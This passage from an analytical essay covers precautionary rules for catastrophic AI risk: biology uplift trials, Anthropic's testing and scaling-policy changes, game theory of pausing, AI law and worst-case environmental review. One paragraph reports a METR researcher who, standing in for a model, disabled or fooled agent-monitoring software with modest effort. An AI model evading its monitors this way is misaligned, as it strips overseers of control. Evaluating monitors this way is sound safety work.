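A threshold trigger can also make information more valuable. Suppose the developer under the one percent rule runs the test anyway, gets a negative result and now puts the probability at 1.16%. Another negative result, from an equally accurate test with independent errors, would lower it to about 0.26%, and the developer could then drop the precaution. Being able to run this further test lowers the expected cost from 20 to about 4.5, so it is worth about 15.5.

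The further test is worth only 7.1 to a developer who weighs costs. That developer has already dropped the precaution and faces an expected cost of 11.6, so the test can save less. The test is worth more under the rule because of a fault in the rule. At 1.16%, the rule still requires a precaution that costs more than the expected loss it prevents, and the developer can't drop it without more evidence.

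When the initial probability is far above the break-even probability, both developers have little reason to run the test. If it is 40%, for example, a negative result lowers it only to 13%, and neither would drop the precaution. The one percent rule discourages research mainly when a test could bring the estimate below the break-even probability but not below the rule's threshold.

### Trials with novices

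Five weeks after Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a trial began testing how much AI models help novices with biology laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts.

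The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The success rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

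| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Five people without AI and four with it succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

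The AI group did better on finer measures. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously, but weak evidence that they did not help at all. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

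AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, and found that AI helped substantially. According to Scale Labs, which took part in the study, novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several of the sets. Both results can hold because someone can know what to do and still fail at the lab work, and an attacker would need both the knowledge and the ability to carry it out.

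The models changed during the laboratory trial. Participants received GPT-5 in the trial's seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6, and by September it had published assessments of at least four more models.

Evidence of danger stays useful for longer than evidence of safety. If a 2025 model had clearly helped novices, its more capable successors almost certainly would too, whereas a finding that it didn't help would be weak evidence about them. But a developer that already has safeguards would drop them only in response to evidence of safety, which goes out of date sooner. The trial therefore had little chance of affecting Anthropic's decision about its own filters, whatever the result.

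A clear positive result could have affected other people's decisions, because it would have strengthened Anthropic's weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. In the example above, if ten other developers faced the same danger and weighed costs, the test would be worth a combined 73 to them, but the developer bound by the one percent rule would still have no reason of its own to pay for it.

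### What Anthropic went on testing

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and the tests it went through. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are in place, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made a value-of-information argument for why it may skip trials with people for models that are not its most capable, since such trials are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". Anthropic used only automated tests for biological and chemical risks in both models.

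Anthropic already treated its models as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it kept the cheap tests for that threshold. These tests had become too easy to be very informative. On one set of virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.59, while experts average 0.22. According to a commentary on a later card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, there is "not much point" in continuing to check this threshold except for small models.

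The expensive work moved to the next threshold, which concerns new weapons that would otherwise take world-leading specialists to develop. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to experts than its predecessor and still made errors that would have ruined their plans. By June, Anthropic considered it a "much less clear judgment" that its new model, Mythos 5, was below this threshold.

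When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, it again had experts and non-experts probe the model for help with weapons. It also paired five biologists with AI specialists for 16 hours to see whether they could match world-leading specialists in designing defences against engineered pathogens.

Extending the example shows why testing moved. Suppose the precaution now prevents only 90% of the loss, and a further measure, also costing 20, would prevent the remaining 10%. The further measure saves 100 if the danger is real, so it is worth buying when the probability of danger is above 20%. The developer doesn't buy it at 5%, but does after a positive test, which raises the probability to about 30%. The test is now worth 1.3, even though the original precaution stays in place whatever the result.

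Tests for the higher threshold could lose their value in the same way as those for the lower one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, but chose to apply expanded safeguards anyway. The tests are also becoming less exact. The commentary on the September card calls them "largely vibe checks", because models keep passing the formal ones. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the same model, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run more evaluations with people.

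This evidence covers only one company, and it doesn't support the strong form of the objection, that developers stop investigating once they act. Anthropic redirected its testing towards decisions it still had to make, and says it is also supporting longer studies of laboratory skills. But its routine tests can no longer produce the evidence that would justify removing the existing safeguards.

### Checking that the safeguards work

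Acting as if a danger were certain strengthens the reason to test the safeguards themselves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fully effective precaution in the original example has been switched off by mistake. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the expected loss from the mistake is 5, so a check that finds and corrects it is worth up to 5. That limit rises to 100 if the catastrophe is certain.

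Anthropic missed a failure of this kind for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of suspicious messages, so nobody received a warning.

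Anthropic later had an AI model search the conversations, and staff who read the most suspicious ones found no clear misuse. But Anthropic changed its February 2026 assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said other gaps like this one were now more likely. A simple check of the contractors' platforms would probably have revealed the problem, unlike a laboratory trial of whether novices can grow cells.

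Outsiders can do some of this checking. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitoring the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, which suggests current models would find it much harder to do the same.

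### Commitments that produce research

Some research exists at least partly because developers made commitments. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop more accurate filters, since it could not release some models without them. The policy also gave it a reason to measure dangerous abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial of this kind with human participants among seven leading developers, run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies and no trial on the list, so a commitment alone was evidently not enough to produce one.

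Developers also pay for research that no commitment strictly requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks in February 2026, but when Opus 4.6 became too capable for the existing tests, the company said it was prioritizing harder ones. A developer may have many reasons to find out what its models can do, including its customers' security and its own reputation.

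A commitment most clearly produces analysis when the commitment is to do the analysis. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, which is why it published the one on Opus 4.6. It had already practised by publishing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on its 2025 models. That report describes the work as preparation for possible future obligations.

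Regular risk reports have since revealed facts that outsiders would not otherwise have known, including the missing filters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of the reports at first but now finds them full of new information, "some of it rather alarming". GovAI values their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

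### Keeping the question open

Officials who planned the 1976 mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu set no points at which to reconsider it. An expiry date would force a review, but letting a safeguard lapse just because time has passed is risky. In the original example, dropping the precaution without new evidence, while the probability is still 5%, raises the expected loss from 20 to 50.

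It is better to let the analysis expire but keep the safeguard until there is a new analysis. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusions also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. A sufficiently different model would therefore need a new assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) limits its assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a single month. For AI, a limit based on the model's abilities makes more sense than one based on a date, because the number of new models can vary widely from year to year.

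A developer can also state in advance what evidence would lead it to drop a precaution. If the developer in the example agrees to drop the precaution after a negative test, the test is again worth 7.3, and somebody has a reason to run it. But this works only if the evidence can be obtained before the next model arrives. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 6.6% of the participants without AI completed the core tasks. By a standard sample-size formula, a new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which would make it more than four times as large as the original.

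Testing a condition based on how far people get through the steps would require fewer participants, but the result would be weaker evidence of whether they could finish. Whatever the condition is, someone with no stake in the result should judge whether the evidence meets it.

Developers could also accept a duty to keep testing. Anthropic originally tested its models at least every three months, but lengthened the interval to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. That prompts it to reconsider what should trigger the next increase, but not to check later whether the current safeguards are still needed. A developer could also easily satisfy a duty to test by running tests that every model passes. The duty would be more useful if the developer had to say, before each test,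 which result would change its safeguards and how.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the main thresholds and committing in advance to which results would trigger each one. With more levels, more results can change the response, so more tests are worth running. The proposal is mainly about adding safeguards, and a developer would have to justify not adding them when the evidence is partial. Reassuring evidence would have the same value only if it could also lead to safeguards being reduced.

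## Will a developer keep such a commitment when it becomes costly?

A developer can easily promise to act on a test result that may be years away. When the result arrives, the developer may have a finished model, customers waiting for it and a rival a few months behind.

People bind themselves in advance partly because they expect to judge badly later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. A developer that sets its safety requirements before it has a dangerous model to sell has little reason yet to weaken them. A known commitment can also change what other people do. A promise to pause may persuade worried researchers to join a company, or rivals to make the same promise.

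Suppose such a promise earns a developer goodwill worth $300 million, and there is a 20% chance that keeping it will cost $500 million. The expected cost is $100 million, so making the promise and keeping it is worth $200 million on average. But by the time a model proves dangerous, the developer already has the goodwill. If breaking the promise would do only $200 million of damage to its reputation, the developer saves money by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

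People who expect the developer to break its promise will not believe it, so the developer will not earn the goodwill. The developer would be better off if breaking the promise cost it more than $500 million, because people would then trust it.

A developer that has made a binding promise may later learn that keeping it would do harm. An escape clause would let the developer break the promise in that case. But if the developer decides when the clause applies, it can also use the clause when keeping the promise would only hurt its own interests.

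### Two developers who may pause or continue

Whether a promise to pause influences a rival depends on what the rival wants. Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or continue. The table shows what each gets from its choice, in arbitrary units.

| Own choice | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

Two developers deciding whether to pause face a prisoner's dilemma. For each, continuing is worth 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

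A developer that commits to pausing no matter what the other does only hurts itself, because the other still does better by continuing, which leaves the first with 0. A commitment to pause if and only if the other does is much more useful. The other developer now gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it pauses. But the first developer could then gain 1 by breaking its word. The commitment works only if breaking it would bring a loss larger than this gain, and if each developer can check that the other has stopped.

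In the next table, pausing together is better than racing ahead alone.

| Own choice | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so neither gains by breaking an agreement. But they need to trust each other, because pausing is the better choice only for a developer that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. A unilateral commitment can succeed here, because if one developer convincingly commits to pausing, the other prefers to pause too. A conditional commitment is safer, since the developer that makes it never pauses alone, but if each promises to pause only after the other has, both may keep waiting.

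The probability of catastrophe can determine which game the developers are playing. Suppose that a catastrophe would reduce each developer's payoff in the first table by 200, and that it is just as likely if one developer continues as if both do. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 2, which lowers the payoff from continuing while the other pauses from 4 to 2. That is less than the 3 from pausing together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. At 0.4%, the payoff from continuing is still 3.2, so the dilemma remains. Evidence of danger can therefore make a joint pause easier to achieve, but it does not make pausing alone more attractive, because the other developer creates the same risk anyway.

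Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, sees little hope in either game at present. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". A company that expects to catch up may prefer a race to a joint pause. Karnofsky gives no payoffs, but if racing were worth 2 to such a company and a joint pause only 1, neither a unilateral nor a conditional commitment by another developer would give it a reason to stop. A developer that made a conditional commitment would at least lose nothing, because it would never have to pause. Karnofsky does not name the companies, which makes his judgement hard to check, and he accepts that the situation could change.

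### Anthropic's pledge and its exceptions

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. If a model passed the next safety level during training, staff would immediately lock down its weights, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the pledge to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

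The 2023 policy allowed for one exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, accepted much of that excuse. Under a new clause, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The clause was in a footnote, according to GovAI. In the main text of the March 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment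 not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind included exceptions in their own 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | What would permit weaker safeguards | What the developer promises in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
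| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI confirms that a rival has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | To announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's exception is the hardest to use, because a rival must already have acted and OpenAI must confirm that it has. Google DeepMind's framework says only that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, which could cover almost any situation. In all three cases the developer itself decides whether the exception applies.

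Such clauses also allow the least careful company to lower standards everywhere. Once one model without safeguards is available, a second may add little to the danger, and a third even less. Each developer can truthfully make this argument, and if they all act on it, none will have safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps only slightly if the rival has no safeguards.

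Anthropic had changed some requirements before it dropped the pledge. Its changelog says that in March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from stolen weights. The argument is plausible, but when a company relaxes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so for the stated reason or because it was convenient.

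### Why Anthropic removed the pledge

Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, before Anthropic had ever paused under it. Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on all developers. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, it also blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company could hardly meet.

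The new policy reversed the default. GovAI explains that the old one started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will do more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both commitments are conditional, so the change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. In that case, the new policy favours continuing, whereas the old one favoured pausing.

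Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he wanted such policies to make staff work urgently on safeguards and to give regulators tested practices to adopt, and that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. He doubts that a lone pause would work as a warning, because in the current climate it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money. He also says the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right but has little confidence that he could specify them in advance.

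Karnofsky also thinks the old policy motivated Anthropic mostly through the embarrassment of missing a public goal, not the threat of a pause. The policy led Anthropic to build filters against biological misuse, which supports his view. But the burden of those filters was manageable, so they are weak evidence that embarrassment would be enough if a safeguard threatened the company's competitive position.

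### Was it a broken promise?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its pledge, because without it the company is more likely to release models that carry unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the change more closely. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and relied on its escape clause, but this would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping one the company would not honour. They worry, though, that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering risk reports like Anthropic's new ones in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals.

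Other critics are harsher. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

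Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the 2023 version did set out a procedure for changing it. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. If employees describe a policy as binding, the company gains trust that the text alone would not have earned. Habryka argues that Anthropic's staff benefited greatly, because the pledge made working there more acceptable to people who feared AI. This benefit resembles the $300 million of goodwill in the example above, which the developer receives before it has to pay for anything.

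These critics don't generally think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees with dropping it, but thinks people should still hold the company accountable. The two positions are compatible because if a company can drop a promise without consequences whenever it has a good argument, people have little reason to rely on its next one. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to, but now regards its commitments as statements of intent.

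### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had. It moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new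 advanced models.

Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. The company had declared on 10 November that its research threshold was met, but that did not automatically hold back any model. Since April, Anthropic has said explicitly that it can pause even when the policy does not require it. Its earlier pledge had obliged it to hold off training until its security was good enough. Nine months after removing that pledge, it was doing this on a small scale.

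Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the delay through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the later training run can use whatever the company has learned by then.

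Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. It would matter more than the six-week delay because it would apply to one model after another.

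Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, so the forecast doesn't show whether they were worthwhile. The announcement of the delay includes no measure of the higher standard, so outsiders can't easily judge whether January is late enough. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

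Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defends the refusal to stop with an example. If rapid AI development has an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and only 60% in anyone else's, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

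But Anthropic can't be sure of winning. If it has a one in three chance, continuing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its participation also makes everyone hurry, lowering both of RogerDearnaley's figures by ten percentage points, the overall chance falls to about 57%, and stopping is better. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's example makes up for this by making other companies more careful.

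He describes how this works in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This can make up for what a developer gives up by being cautious, at least when it gives up little. A long pause means giving up much more, and rivals in a stag hunt would join one only if they expected others to pause too. A delay that Anthropic announced after it had begun, with no stated rule for when it would delay again, gives them little reason to expect that.

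### What the law requires

Legislation can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other developer did. California, New York and the European Union have not imposed such a fine. Their rules grew partly out of voluntary policies like Anthropic's, which eleven other companies had imitated by early 2026, according to GovAI.

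California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and choose safeguards. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

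New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it commit to adopt a safety framework and to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

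The American laws would not have prevented Anthropic from removing its pledge, because they let each company decide what safeguards to promise. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the law does not necessarily enforce its voluntary policy. A $1 million fine is small for a company that would lose hundreds of millions by pausing. Requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish may even encourage them to promise less.

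Amodei now wants the US government to be able to block the release and internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was narrower and covered only imminent catastrophes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law.

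A federal power of this kind would apply to every American developer at once, so none would have to pause alone. It would not stop Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

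## What do false alarms cost, and how have such rules fared in other fields?

Planners usually don't have enough money to guard against every danger. Suppose two threats would each cause a loss of 1,000. One has a probability of 1% and the other 50%, and the budget can halve the expected loss from only one of them. Choosing the first saves 5 on average, and choosing the second saves 250. A planner who treats both as certain expects to save 500 either way, so has no reason to prefer the second. If the planner tosses a coin, the average saving is 127.5, about half of what choosing the second would save.

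The planner does even worse if the unlikely threat would cause a slightly larger loss, say 1,100. Treating both threats as certain, the planner spends the whole budget on the unlikely one, because halving it seems to save 550 and halving the other seems to save only 500. The expected saving is then 5.5, when it could have been 250.

A threshold trigger has the same weakness. Both threats reach a 1% threshold, so both call for the full response. Raising the threshold to 5% excludes the first threat, but the rule would still treat a 6% threat the same as a 50% one. It is better to use the threshold only to decide which threats deserve attention, then rank those by how much each dollar is expected to save. This ranking doesn't require accurate probabilities. Even if the planner overestimated the first threat fivefold and underestimated the second fivefold, the estimates would be 5% and 10%,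 and the second would still rank higher.

### When false alarms are worth paying for

If the estimates are accurate, someone who acts on a 1% probability of catastrophe will be responding to a false alarm about 99 times in 100. Responding is still worthwhile if each response is sure to prevent the loss and costs less than 1% of it.

To judge a rule, we need to consider how much harm each response does, not just how often the rule raises false alarms or whether one particular alarm was false. A hundred unnecessary laboratory tests may do less harm than one unnecessary war, like the one the United States began in Iraq in 2003.

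### Precautions that create new dangers

Some precautions create new risks that matter more than their price. Treating a catastrophe as certain can make these risks look acceptable when they aren't, because it exaggerates the benefit of the precaution. Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe but adds 2 percentage points of new risk, perhaps by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. If the original risk is 5%, the precaution lowers it by 0.5 points, so the total rises to about 6.5%. But someone who treats the original catastrophe as certain thinks the precaution removes 10 points, and will accept the 2 points of new risk.

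Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), argue that a safety measure could make AI more dangerous even if it works as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

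Their argument about AI has the same structure. An AI system is certain to fail eventually, where a failure is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful, so we should expect them to make things worse. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

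Optimists reply that safety may improve fast enough to prevent the failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also think that near-perfect control gets increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety usually kept pace with danger, a brief lapse in a very powerful system could be disastrous.

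Safety measures need to be more reliable if a late failure would do much more damage than an early one. Suppose an early failure would do 100 units of damage and a late one 1,000. Measures that postpone the failure are then worthwhile only if they have more than a 90% chance of preventing it for good. If a late failure would do 200 units of damage, the chance only has to be more than 50%. Nobody has measured either the difference in damage or the chance of permanent prevention for AI.

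Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some ways of doing this are valuable, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they think that most depend on the same fallible people and devices, and that some may encourage faster AI development.

Another objection is that total harm matters, not the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, they agree that we should, even though the first attack would then be much larger. But they argue that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain, and a small early one might prompt people to prevent them.

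The argument applies best to safeguards that let a developer build or release something it would otherwise have held back. It gives little reason to remove filters from a model that the developer will release anyway, and it doesn't count against halting, which keeps the climber near the ground. It also depends heavily on its first premise, because Cappelen and colleagues turn a case for safeguards into a case against them by treating failure as certain even with the precaution. An as-if-certain rule treats a catastrophe as certain only if nobody takes the precaution.

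### Worst cases in environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees these studies, issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked information that mattered to its decision and could not obtain it, or could do so only at exorbitant cost. If the agency still wanted to proceed, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In a study of a proposed oil port, for example, an agency might have to describe what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo.

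This rule was much milder than maximin. It required agencies to analyse the worst case but not to guard against it, so an agency could still approve a project that might end in disaster. Even so, agencies resented the time and expense. In 1983 the Council suggested applying the rule only to outcomes above some minimum probability. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms, and the Council dropped the idea the next year.

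The Council also worried, in its proposal to change the rule, that judges were using it to demand more of agencies than was reasonable (CEQ, 1985). It withdrew the requirement in 1986, calling worst-case analysis an "unproductive and ineffective method" that could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation" (Federal Register, 1986).

The new rule still required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "pure conjecture". Like Henry Shue's requirement that people understand how a disaster could happen, this sets a minimum standard of evidence instead of a minimum probability. Agencies also had to obtain missing information that was essential to their choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If they couldn't obtain it, they had to disclose what was missing and explain why it mattered.

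One appeals court continued to demand worst-case analysis after the change. The Forest Service had studied a plan for a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. State wildlife officials warned that the herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a 15% loss. The effect on the herd depended heavily on what private landowners would build nearby, which nobody knew. The court ruled that if the Forest Service could not get adequate information about the deer, it had to analyse the worst case.

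In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The justices held that the Act had never required worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to replace its rule with one that would inform decisions without "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

Less than six weeks before the judgment, the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef and spilled over ten million gallons of oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound. A legal commentary, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic, since the spill overwhelmed the efforts to contain it. But the new rule didn't exclude such disasters, because tankers had run aground before and an agency could hardly have dismissed a large spill as conjecture.

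Agencies made many of the requests to change the old rule, and business and industry sent 81 of the 184 comments on the 1985 proposal. The change is therefore better evidence that worst-case analysis was burdensome than that it was useless. The Council's solution is still a good one for other fields because it kept unlikely catastrophes under review, required evidence for them, and made missing information a reason to investigate.

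### Planning for the largest pipe break

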